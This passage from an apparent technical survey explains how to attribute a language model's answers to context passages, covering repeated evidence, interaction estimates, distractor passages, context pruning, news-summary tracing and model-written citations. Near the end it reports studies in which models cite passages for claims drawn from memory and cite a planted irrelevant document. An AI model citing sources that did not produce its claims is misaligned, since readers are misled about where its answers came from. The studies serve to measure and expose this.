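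The samples are small, and the researchers selected documents in which they could locate the copies. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also failed a preset check, because too many of their answers stayed the same when the researchers covered a supposedly unique fact. In most of those cases the fact was still visible elsewhere, for example in a picture. This would make the measured effect too small, so the main conclusion holds.

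They also ran ContextCite on the text-only model with 128 ablations. The marked passage had an average score of 32.8 when it was the only source of the fact and 10.1 when there were copies. All the copies together scored 30.6. With copies, the marked passage's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a tool that displays only the top five sources would often leave it out. The rankings for individual answers were unstable between 64 and 128 ablations, and only the averages are reliable. The linear fit in the *Harbour Light* example similarly divides the weight between two copies, giving each 1.10 of the 2.20 that P2 would get alone.

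Grouping copies requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues tested an automatic procedure with these steps:

1. A model reads the passage under test and writes down the fact it supplies, along with the names and numbers in it.
2. A search finds other blocks of text that contain those names or numbers, or that closely match the fact.
3. The model checks whether each of these blocks establishes the same fact by itself.
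4. The test covers the original passage and all the blocks that passed the check.

This lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% on the three models in the full comparison. The reduction was 78% of that achieved by covering the hand-annotated copies at the same level of detail. Skipping the check in step 3 removed more answers, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies, compared with 61% with the check. Numbers such as "41%" often recur in a report with a different meaning. Across whole documents, the procedure still found only about half of the pages with copies, so an answer that survives may depend on a copy it missed.

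### Estimating interactions between sources

An *interaction* is the part of two sources' joint effect that their separate effects do not explain. For sources i and j, with the rest of the context fixed as S, it is

interaction = g(S with both) − g(S with i) − g(S with j) + g(S)

The interaction between P1 and P2 without P4 is 4.39, which is positive because the two passages have a larger effect together than separately. The interaction between P2 and P4 with P1 present is −4.39, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Kang and colleagues interpreted the signs the same way for a model's description of a picture of a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative ones, which suggests redundancy.

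Four or five passages have few enough combinations to test directly. A context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so older methods that list every group become impractical. SPEX avoids the list by assuming that only a few groups matter and choosing its ablations so that it can work out which ones. It still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 sources. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold with a method that is also easier to follow:

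1. Mask random subsets of the sources and run the language model on each version, recording how likely the original answer is.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into a coefficient for each group of sources, and keep only the largest, of which about 200 were enough in their tests.
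4. If it improves the predictions on held-out ablations, re-estimate those coefficients by regression.

Trees suit this task because they check for one source after another. For *Harbour Light*, a single tree can first check whether the context includes P1. If P1 is missing, the tree predicts −2.20. If P1 is present, it checks for P2 and, if P2 is missing, for P4. It then predicts 2.20 if either copy is present and −2.20 if both are missing. This reproduces all eight combinations exactly, which no linear model can do.

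The coefficients in step 3 come from a Fourier transform, which for a group T among n sources is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| g(S)

The sum runs over every subset S of the sources, and |S∩T| counts the members of T that S keeps. For the three relevant *Harbour Light* passages, the results are:

| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | −0.55 |
| P1 | −1.65 |
| P2 | −0.55 |
| P4 | −0.55 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.55 |
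| P1 and P4 | 0.55 |
| P2 and P4 | −0.55 |
| P1, P2 and P4 | 0.55 |

A passage's weight in the linear fit is −2 times its single-passage coefficient, so P1's weight is 3.30. A passage's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over every group T that includes the passage and has an odd number of members. For P1 this is −2 × (−1.65 + 0.55/3), or 2.93. The pair coefficients give the interactions that single scores omit. A pair's average interaction is four times its coefficient, which is 2.20 for P1 with either copy and −2.20 for the two copies.

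Coefficients for larger groups are harder to interpret. The coefficient for P1, P2 and P4 together is as large as any pair's, although the model never needs all three. A large three-way coefficient shows that the effects are not additive, but finding out why still requires testing the combinations.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets, including HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences with Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the datasets, its predictions for new ablations were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a LASSO fit like ContextCite's. As the number of ablations grew, LASSO's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving. Removing the sources that ProxySPEX selected also changed the output more than removing those with the largest LASSO weights. These gains took many runs of the model, between about 1,300 and 5,300 for a context of 100 sentences, compared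 with 32 to 256 in the ContextCite evaluations.

ProxySPEX also assumes that a group has a large coefficient only if its smaller subgroups do. Two passages that change the answer only when both are present satisfy this assumption, because each still has an effect on average. Butler and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, which is limited support for assuming it in long question-answering contexts. In simulations without this pattern, the trees performed worse.

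Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences marked in HotpotQA, using Llama-3.2-3B. SPEX's ten most important groups contained a larger share of marked sentences than the top ten from two methods that list every group of up to three sentences. In one context of 128 sentences, the most important group of three consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This is better evidence of multi-step reasoning than three separate high scores, because it shows that the sentences' effects on the answer depended on one another. Measuring the probability of the answer for each of the eight ways to keep or remove the three sentences would strengthen this evidence and take only eight more runs.

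### Claims that follow from the answer's earlier sentences

The second statement of a fact may be in the model's own response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", where the context mentions the year of birth. Attribution should trace the first sentence to that passage but may find nothing for the second, because the method keeps the first sentence fixed and the model can work out the age from it.

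Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the passage lowers the probability of the first sentence from 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 2.89 in log-probability, and that of the second from 0.95 to 0.94, a drop of 0.01. The second sentence then appears to have no source in the context, although the context both supports it and led the model to it.

Treating both sentences as one claim would give a drop of 2.90, but almost all of that comes from the first sentence. The total would be about the same if the second sentence were made up and unrelated to the passage.

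A better remedy is to trace the claim in two stages, much as one can trace an answer through a reasoning model's written reasoning:

1. Treat the earlier sentences of the response as sources, alongside those in the context, and find which of them the claim depends on.
2. Treat each influential earlier sentence as a claim, and attribute it to the context.

The first stage should trace "He is 34 years old" to "He was born in 1990", and the second should trace that sentence to the passage. The second stage can usually reuse the existing ablations of the context, but the first needs new runs because ordinary ablations never remove parts of the response.

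Removing one source at a time in the first stage can fail for the same reason as with P2 and P4. The model can calculate the age from the passage when only its earlier sentence is missing, and it can use that sentence when only the passage is missing, so both score zero. The first stage must therefore also remove the two together in some ablations, either at random, as ContextCite does, or by deleting the passage whenever it deletes the sentence that restates it.

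The two stages give a chain of sources, but adding or multiplying their scores would not be meaningful. The chain can also be incomplete. For example, the model needs the current year to get from 1990 to 34. If the prompt doesn't state that year, neither stage will find a source for it.

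## Distractor passages

Most searches return some distractors, passages that look relevant but do not help answer the question. A distractor's score should depend on whether the model ignored it, took a wrong answer from it, or gave the right answer with less confidence because of it.

### What score a distractor should get

In the *Harbour Light* example, the distractor is P3, which states that the crew shot the film in Iceland. If the model writes "The director of *Harbour Light* was born in Norway" and would have been just as likely to write it without P3, then P3's removal score is zero. A method that compares wording may still rank P3 above P2, because P3 contains the film's title and P2 doesn't. A method that compares meanings could make the same mistake.

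*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives an example of a distractor that causes a wrong answer. The question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again". One passage correctly linked the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another, which a language model had written for the experiment, called it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open-weight model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when a passage about other Willie Nelson songs replaced the misleading one. A corroborative search should find no support for the wrong answer, because the misleading passage denies it, but a good contributive method should give that passage a high score.

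A distractor can also make the right answer less likely while leaving it the most likely answer. Suppose "Norway" has a probability of 0.90 with all three passages and 0.95 without P3. The odds are 9 to 1 with P3 and 19 to 1 without it, so P3's leave-one-out score is log(9) − log(19) = −0.75. In log-probability the score is only −0.05, because a probability of 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10. Log-odds therefore make it easier to spot a distractor when the model is confident.

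The sign of a passage's score depends on which answer we trace. If "Iceland" has a probability of 0.08 with P3 and 0.01 without it, P3 scores +2.15 for "Iceland". Scoring the runner-up answer as well as the one the model gave shows which answer the distractor made more likely.

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite can all produce negative scores. Average attention, gradient norms and Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot, because they add up quantities that are never below zero. TracLLM cannot either, because its final score is the largest of three numbers, one of which is a probability.

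### Which passages mislead models most

Amiraz and colleagues measure distraction by giving a model the question and a single irrelevant passage. The prompt tells the model to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain the answer. The passage's *distracting effect* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A model may also answer without using the passage because it learned the answer in training, so the measure works best for ranking passages for the same question. It tests the passage alone, whereas a removal score measures the passage's effect in a full context.

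In tests of seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, irrelevant passages tended to be more distracting the higher a search ranked them. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. Better search therefore finds more of the relevant passages, but the irrelevant ones it returns are also more harmful.

They also had a language model write four kinds of distractor: passages on a related topic, passages about a hypothetical situation, passages that deny a wrong answer, and passages that present a wrong answer as uncertain. The passages that present a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting on average, and the related-topic passages were the least.

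On Natural Questions, pairing the relevant passage with one whose distracting effect was below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A passage with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Passages that were more distracting for one model tended to be more distracting for the others, which the researchers take as a sign that distraction is a property of the passage itself. But the size of the effect varied widely between models. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

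Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found larger drops in models that reason before they answer. They added either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for the question. These are some of their scores on MuSiQue:

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Distractor written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
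| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

A high score without distractors did not predict a high score with them. Purpose-written distractors are probably more harmful than most search results, so the last column is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. Lee and colleagues also found that the models' uncertainty grew as distractors accumulated, which negative scores should reflect.

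### How number and position matter

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the context at a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens and varied the share of hard distractors. These were passages that a keyword search had matched to the question but that did not contain the answer. The rest of the context was one relevant passage plus filler or random Wikipedia text. The first hard distractors caused most of the fall in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total fall.

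They explain this with the way attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens. If a share p of the distractor text is hard, the attention on the relevant passage is

attention = 1 / (1 + (1−p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the competition for attention from distractors if all of them are weak, b is the competition if all are hard, and c is the competition from the remaining tokens. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, b was about 340 times a. Raising p from 0 to 10% therefore multiplies the competition from distractors by about 35, while raising p from 10% to 100% multiplies it by only about another 10.

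If a context contains dozens of hard distractors, removing one should barely change the answer's probability, so leave-one-out attribution may score each close to zero even though together they do a lot of harm. The method fails in much the same way when several passages repeat a fact.

Adding distractors also lowers accuracy in short prompts. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the accuracy of a small model called nanochat fell from 0.447 with one distractor to 0.378 with four. Accuracy was lowest when the passage with the answer was between distractors.

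Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, varied the position of a hard distractor among weak ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, its distracting effect was 36–44% at the beginning or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle. In prompts with five passages, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average when it was in the middle and about 7 when it was last, next to the question.

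With real search results, putting the best passages at the start and end of the list made no significant difference compared with random order. Cuconasu and colleagues found at least one hard distractor among the top ten results for more than 60% of questions. The search tends to rank these distractors near the relevant passages, so any rule that moves the top results to favorable positions moves the distractors there too.

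### Answering again from the top sources

If distractors lower accuracy, removing them should improve the answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with ContextCite:

1. Generate an answer from the full context.
2. Score the sentences for that answer with 256 ablations, and select the k highest.
3. Generate a new answer from the selected sources alone.

Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 random questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Pruning raised the average F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, on both datasets.

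On HotpotQA, pruning kept the whole paragraph around each of the k selected sentences, with k ranging from 2 to 16. The new context therefore had at most two paragraphs at k = 2 but could include all ten at k = 16. On Natural Questions, pruning kept only the selected sentences, with k ranging from 8 to 128. The articles there average 103 sentences, so many would have stayed whole at k = 128.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used AT2 to prune whole passages on 4,000 HotpotQA questions. They compared the resulting F1 with the F1 from the full context and the F1 from only the two relevant passages. The model did substantially better with just those two than with the full context, so the other eight passages made its answers worse. Pruning with AT2 raised F1 above the full-context baseline, and it helped more than pruning with average attention or with ContextCite's method at 32 ablations.

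Some of the gain may come from a shorter context. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens and removed either hard distractors or random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard distractors did better only at 27,000 tokens, when hard distractors made up 3% of the remaining distractors in that context and 97% in the other. HotpotQA contexts are far shorter, so length should matter less there. Length also can't explain why AT2 beat the other methods when all of them kept the same number of passages.

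### When pruning can correct a wrong answer

The scores in step 2 describe the first answer, even if it is wrong. Keeping the sources of a wrong answer may still help the model correct it, because the model may have misread the right passage. Suppose that P2 reads "Anna Berg was born in Norway and grew up in Iceland", and the model answers "Iceland" when asked where she was born. P2 is the main source of the error, so pruning keeps it. With fewer other passages in the context, the model may now read P2 correctly. Keeping whole paragraphs makes this more likely, because the sentence that the model needed may be next to the one it misused.

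Pruning fails when the wrong answer comes from a distractor. With the original passages, "Iceland" might have a probability of 0.60 when all three are present, 0.05 without P3 and 0.80 without P2. P3 then scores 3.35, and P2 scores −0.98 because it makes "Iceland" less likely. A passage with no effect scores zero, so pruning would discard P2, which contains the right answer, before it discarded irrelevant passages.

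Deleting P3 and asking again would work better here. But if the first answer had been right, deleting its top source would remove the evidence for it, so this step makes sense only when there is reason to doubt the answer. Average F1 rose in the experiments, so pruning must have improved more answers than it damaged.

Pruning also can't supply a passage that the search never found. In *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025), Lahmy and Yozevitch address this with a system that lists the facts still missing, searches for each one, and swaps the least useful passage for a better one, so the number of passages stays fixed. On 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, the system with five passages scored 8 points higher in accuracy than a method that only prunes a longer list of search results.

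### Shapley Context Pruning

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of wrong first answers by scoring sentences before the model answers, without using that model. A small network with 3 million parameters takes the question and any set of sentences, and scores how useful the set is. The method then estimates each sentence's Shapley value from random orderings of the sentences (50 by default), using the network's score in place of the claim's log-odds.

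The network learns from sentences that people have marked as supporting the answer. For each pair of a supporting sentence i and another sentence j, training minimises

max(0, 0.15 − (Shapley value of i − Shapley value of j))

The penalty disappears once the supporting sentence scores 0.15 higher. These scores are Shapley values of predicted usefulness, so despite the name they are closer to corroborative than contributive scores.

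With about half of the text kept, the method beat the other pruning methods on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly better without pruning. These are the shares of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Dataset | Full context | Shapley Context Pruning | Provence, another pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.791 | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.785 |
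| MuSiQue | 0.533 | 0.466 | 0.463 |

Distractors may hurt a stronger model less than they hurt Llama-3-8B, so that the evidence lost in pruning outweighs the benefit. In a separate HotpotQA test judged by a language model, pruning raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.589 to 0.861. That result is hard to believe, because deleting half the sentences at random also raised its score, to 0.734, but lowered the scores of the three other models by 0.19 to 0.28. Shapley Context Pruning raised those three models' scores by 0.02 to 0.09.

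The MuSiQue figure comes from a network trained on a different dataset, MS MARCO. Networks trained on MuSiQue matched its labels very closely but led to fewer correct answers, 0.441 at best. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which mark whole paragraphs as support, including many unhelpful sentences.

Another comparison used the same trained network for Shapley values and leave-one-out. On HotpotQA, the chance of ranking a supporting sentence above another sentence was 0.784 with Shapley values and 0.779 with leave-one-out, but leave-one-out took less than half the time. In a test with five facts planted in a long text, leave-one-out recovered 68.5% of them on average over three levels of pruning. Shapley values recovered 65.5% with 50 random orders and needed about 500 to match leave-one-out.

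The case for Shapley values therefore rests on repeated evidence, for which the paper offers one constructed example. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it:

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The old manual gives a dose of 5 mg | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| An update changes the dose to 8 mg | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
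| Gu Ning issued the update | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg change | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Leave-one-out gives almost no credit to the four sentences that repeat one another, while both methods score the outdated dose below zero. A negative score means that the network rates the context as less useful with the sentence in it. Only a removal test on a given language model can show whether the old dose would make that model less likely to answer "8 mg". Zero is not a reliable cut-off for these scores. In another of the paper's examples, only three of the 29 sentences in a conversation scored above zero.

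## News summaries

When a user asks where a film's director was born, only a few words could be the answer, and most of the context is irrelevant. But nearly any sentence of an article could end up in its summary, so the probability of a summary sentence depends on both the content the model includes and how it words that content.

A detail can also get a small negative score without contradicting anything in the summary. If the summary can have only three sentences, there is room for only some of the details, so deleting an omitted one from the article may make the model slightly more likely to report the facts it included.

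A summary sentence often merges facts from different parts of the article, while a short answer usually states only one. News articles also repeat their main facts in the opening, captions and body, which lowers the attribution score of each copy. CNN/DailyMail has no labels showing which sentences support a summary, so researchers can test attributions there by removing text, but not by comparing them with human labels.

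### How many article sentences affect a claim

In the CNN/DailyMail experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked for summaries of up to three sentences and traced each sentence separately. They used only articles short enough to leave at least 512 tokens for the response within Llama-3-8B's limit of 8,192. The longest article had 172 sentences.

By the factor-of-two test, 95% of summary claims had 11 or fewer relevant sentences, compared with 6 or fewer for Natural Questions. The difference is much larger as a share of the context. Eleven sentences are about a third of an average news article, while six are about 6% of an average Wikipedia article in that sample. Both counts are 95th percentiles, so a typical claim has fewer relevant sentences.

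Part of the gap may come from the length of the claims. A 40-token sentence becomes half as likely if each token's probability falls by 1.7%, whereas for a five-token answer each token's probability must fall by 13%. Summary sentences are probably longer on average than answers to questions, so more article sentences can pass the factor-of-two test through small effects on many words.

A fixed list of the top three or five sources is riskier for summaries than for answers. If a claim has 11 relevant sentences, such a list could leave out more than half of them.

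### One summary sentence, three facts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example from an article about 666Bet, an online gambling firm. Llama-3-70B summarised it in three sentences. They traced the second, which states three facts: the firm has deals with two football clubs, the UK gambling regulator suspended its licence, and its website is offline. These are the four article sentences with the highest ContextCite scores:

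| Fact in the summary sentence | Matching article sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with West Bromwich Albion and Leicester City | The online firm announced the deals last summer | 26.3 |
| Licence suspended | The Gambling Commission suspended the licence last week | 20.8 |
| Deals with the two clubs, again | 666Bet announced the deals last summer | 11 |
| Website offline | The firm's website is currently offline | 8.01 |

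The top source accounts for only 40% of the total of these four scores, and it explains only the club deals. It contains nothing about the licence or the website, so an editor who checked it alone could not trace an error about the licence suspension.

Keeping the top two sources would still leave out the website. The website's source has the lowest score of the four, but the model may have relied on the article just as much for that fact. The score reflects the whole summary sentence, and only a small part of that sentence is about the website. Names such as "West Bromwich Albion" are also hard to guess without the article, so removing their source causes a large drop.

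The two sentences about the club deals say almost the same thing, yet one scores more than twice as high as the other. This may be because the higher-scoring sentence gives the club's full name, as the summary does, while the other calls it "West Brom".

Llama-3-8B also merged sentences when it summarized the same article. Its first claim was that police had arrested Paul Bell, a director of the firm, at Heathrow airport in a £21m fraud probe, along with six others. The sentence about Bell's arrest at Heathrow scored 34.3, the article's opening sentence about the fraud probe scored 19.1, and the sentence about the six other arrests scored 18.4. A later sentence that repeats the arrest and the £21m figure scored 10.8.

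Merged facts need not be a problem for ContextCite's linear model if each comes from a different article sentence, as in the Antarctica example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted predicted against actual log-odds for 16 random examples each from CNN/DailyMail and Natural Questions, using 256 ablations. The median rank correlation was 0.95 for CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.81 for Natural Questions answers, so the linear model seems to suit summaries at least as well as answers, even though a summary claim depends on more sentences.

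### Splitting the sentence into single facts

The remedy for the 666Bet sentence is to trace its three facts separately. Each fact is a continuous span of words in the summary, so each can be treated as its own claim. This takes three regressions instead of one but no more runs of the model. The words about the licence should then lead to the sentence about the Gambling Commission, and the words about the website to the sentence that scored only 8.01.

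Not every fact splits this cleanly. In Llama-3-8B's opening sentence, the fact that six other people were arrested depends on "was arrested" near the start and "along with six others" at the end. It is safer to score the original words "along with six others" and use "Six other people were arrested" only as a label for the reader, because a score for the rewritten version would describe a sentence that the model did not write.

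Splitting also gives the reader more to check. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, found an average of 2.6 facts per sentence in the texts they studied, which were summaries of several news articles and long answers to questions. At that rate, a three-sentence summary contains about eight facts. Their system therefore traces only what the reader selects:

1. The reader highlights some words in the summary.
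2. A language model rewrites them as a statement that makes sense alone, for example by replacing "his" with a name.
3. The system looks for the shortest pieces of the articles that support the statement.

The last step is corroborative attribution. Hirsch and colleagues tried doing this either by prompting a language model or by comparing the summarising model's internal representations of the summary and the articles. Prompting worked much better. For the news summaries, the table shows how often an automatic entailment check found that the selected text supported a fact. *Attribute First* is an earlier method that selects pieces of the articles and then writes each summary sentence from them.

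| Text shown to the reader | Average length, in content words | Supports the fact as worded in the summary | Supports the stand-alone statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the articles | 1,682 | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| Pieces selected from the articles for one fact | 32 | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| Pieces that Attribute First used for the whole sentence | 33 | 80.3% | 58.0% |
| Pieces selected from those for one fact | 15 | 71.5% | 42.4% |

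The text selected for a single fact was about one-fiftieth the length of the full articles, but it often lacked the context that the fact needed. When Hirsch and colleagues judged 20 examples of each kind themselves, the share of stand-alone statements with full support fell from 91.5% to 39.0%. In one case, the selected text listed the issues at Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings but did not mention the Supreme Court.

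They also used human-labelled data to estimate how much reading is necessary. Supporting one fact took 128 characters of article text on average, and supporting a whole summary sentence took 231, so tracing single facts saves about 45%. (The paper puts the saving at 54%, but it compares the 128 characters with 278.5, which is the table's figure for supporting one fact with whole article sentences.)

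A sensible compromise is to score short phrases but show the reader the full article sentences and any earlier sentence that identifies the people involved. An interface could also reveal the evidence in stages. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface for cited answers that lets a reader open a sentence to see its separate claims, then the excerpts for each claim, and then those excerpts in their original documents.

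### Summaries of several articles

When several outlets cover the same event, they repeat one another even more than a single article repeats itself. They can also disagree. Suppose that article A reports 30 deaths in an accident, articles B and C report 47, and the summary says 47. These probabilities are invented:

| Articles kept | Probability of "47" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 1.39 |
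| B and C | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A and either B or C | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A only | 0.02 | −3.89 |

B and C each have a leave-one-out score of only 0.54, but removing them together lowers the log-odds by 5.28. A's score is −1.56 because A makes "47" less likely. A search for supporting text would return B and C but not A, so a negative score may be the only sign that the outlets disagree. An editor should therefore look at articles with clearly negative scores as well as those with high ones.

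Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, builds the links to the articles before writing the summary. The system, called CAMS, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and has five steps:

1. The language model lists the single facts in each article and copies the words that state each one.
2. Ordinary software finds the copied words in the article and records their position. It drops any fact whose words it can't find.
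3. The system groups facts from different articles that mean the same thing and flags those that contradict each other.
4. A small model selects the groups that are important and well supported, avoiding repetition.
5. The language model writes the summary from the selected facts and ends each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. A separate model checks each sentence against the recorded words, and the system repairs or drops the sentences that fail.

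The third step has to separate different facts that have similar wording. "30 killed" and "47 killed" are very similar by most measures of meaning, so an entailment model must confirm that each fact in a matched pair implies the other. Without this check, the share of correctly matched pairs fell from 90% to 71%.

One of Guan's examples is a set of articles about a drug recall. Three of them reported in different words that US regulators had put the recall in the most serious class, and CAMS linked one summary sentence to all three. The articles gave conflicting causes. The company blamed an outside solvent supplier, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A summary generated with a single prompt mentioned only the supplier.

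Guan tested how well the systems find repeated facts, using 450 facts from human-written summaries. People had marked support for each fact in at least two articles. CAMS found 64% of the marked support and Attribute First found 38%. CAMS was also more precise, at 75% against 61%. Without the grouping step, CAMS found 31% of the marked support, so its advantage comes from grouping the facts and not just from splitting the articles into smaller pieces.

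On 245 stories with about ten articles each, CAMS's summaries included both sides of 61% of the conflicts between outlets, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for a single prompt. Guan set CAMS to include both sides whenever it selects conflicting facts, which may explain some of the difference.

Three annotators also checked 255 claims from the news summaries of each system, seeing only the text that the system cited:

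| System | Claims with full support | Average checking time per claim | Processing time per summary | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, citing passages | 68% | 31 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Attribute First | 82% | 14 seconds | 28 seconds | 2.5 |
| CAMS | 89% | 9 seconds | 75 seconds | 8 |

CAMS takes 65 seconds longer than a single prompt to produce a summary, but a reader makes up that time after checking three claims. Most of the time saved comes from citing shorter text, since Attribute First already cuts checking time by more than half.

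Guan's method guarantees that every sentence can be traced to an exact place in an article, but not that this place caused the sentence. The model writes the labels at the end of each sentence, so it could cite one group of facts and draw on another. A removal test could check this by leaving out each group in turn. This would take at most a few dozen short runs, because the writing step sees only the selected groups, and a set of articles yields about 36 groups before selection. Copies of a fact are already together in one group, which avoids most of the problem with repeated evidence. The test needs token probabilities, which are available from the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models Guan used to run CAMS.

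Such a test would cover only the writing step. An article can also affect what the summary includes, because CAMS treats facts that appear in more articles as more important. If three articles report the same fact, removing one might drop the fact from the summary, even though the other two still report it.

### Details that the model adds

Models sometimes add background that the article does not contain. Suppose a summary of the 666Bet article mentions "West Bromwich Albion, a West Midlands club", but the article never gives the club's location. The model can supply "West Midlands" from prior knowledge once it has written the club's name. The name stays fixed during attribution, so removing the sentences about the club deals might only lower the probability of "West Midlands" from 0.60 to 0.57, a drop of 0.05 in log-probability.

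Word order can change this result. In "the West Midlands club West Bromwich Albion", the location comes before the name. Without the sentences about the club deals, the model is unlikely to mention a West Midlands club, so the probability of the location might fall from 0.20 to 0.005, a drop of 3.69 in log probability. Those sentences therefore get a high score for the location even though they do not contain it. They influenced the choice of club, but the location still came from the model's prior knowledge.

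These additions are easy to miss when the claim is a whole sentence, because the words that come from the article dominate the score. Tracing the added phrase separately reveals its near-zero score, but a fact that the article states twice can also score near zero. Removing the whole article distinguishes the two cases, because the probability should fall sharply for the repeated fact but barely change for a detail that the model can supply from the club's name.

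For the version with the location first, no removal test is enough, and someone has to check whether the high-scoring sentences state the detail. CAMS automates this check by testing every fact in a summary sentence against the cited words. Without this check, a measure of the share of facts that the articles support fell from 0.90 to 0.85. The check would also reject "West Midlands", although it is true, unless a cited passage gave the club's location.

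## Citations the model writes itself

A model can also cite its own sources. Developers number the passages in the prompt and ask the model to end each sentence with a marker such as [2], or train it to do so. This form of attribution needs the least computation, because the markers add only a few tokens to the answer and require no extra runs of the model. It also works through interfaces that return only text.

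The model predicts a citation marker as it does any other token, from all the text before it, including the sentence it has just written. Developers usually train and test citations on whether the cited passage supports the sentence, so a model can learn to cite the passage that best matches a finished sentence, even if a different passage led it to write that sentence.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) compares the common ways of producing citations. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents that support it, so their citations cannot show how the model arrived at the answer. Other systems prompt the model to write the answer and the citations together. Those citations may reflect what the model used, but they are not guaranteed to.

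### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the claim. For a citation to be *faithful*, three things must be true:

- The cited document is one of those in the context.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

A faithful citation is therefore both corroborative and contributive. If a model misreads a passage and cites it, the citation is not faithful by this definition, even though the passage caused the claim.

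Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that says it is Berlin. The model could answer "Berlin" and cite the document whether the answer came from the document or from its training, and a reader couldn't tell which. The citation is correct either way, but it is faithful only if the answer came from the document. Otherwise it is post-rationalised.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often models cite passages for claims that come from memory. They took a number, often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory. On ASQA, the share of such claims ranged from 1.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

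The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory and for 93% to 98% of the claims from the passages. Whether a claim has a citation is therefore almost no evidence of whether it came from memory or from a passage.

The estimates depend on how far the date is changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the old one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may answer from memory because the new date is implausible, even though it would have used the passage if the date had been correct.

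### Planting words from the answer

Adding an irrelevant document should not change a faithful citation, provided that the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. They used questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages each, and followed four steps:

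1. Generate an answer with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. Copy the cited words into a document that does not support the claim. Here, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Generate the answer again with the altered document in the context.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same words.

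In this example it did, alongside the two original passages. The percentages below cover only cases where the same words reappeared in the new answer.

| Document that received the words | Cases | Same words reappeared | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
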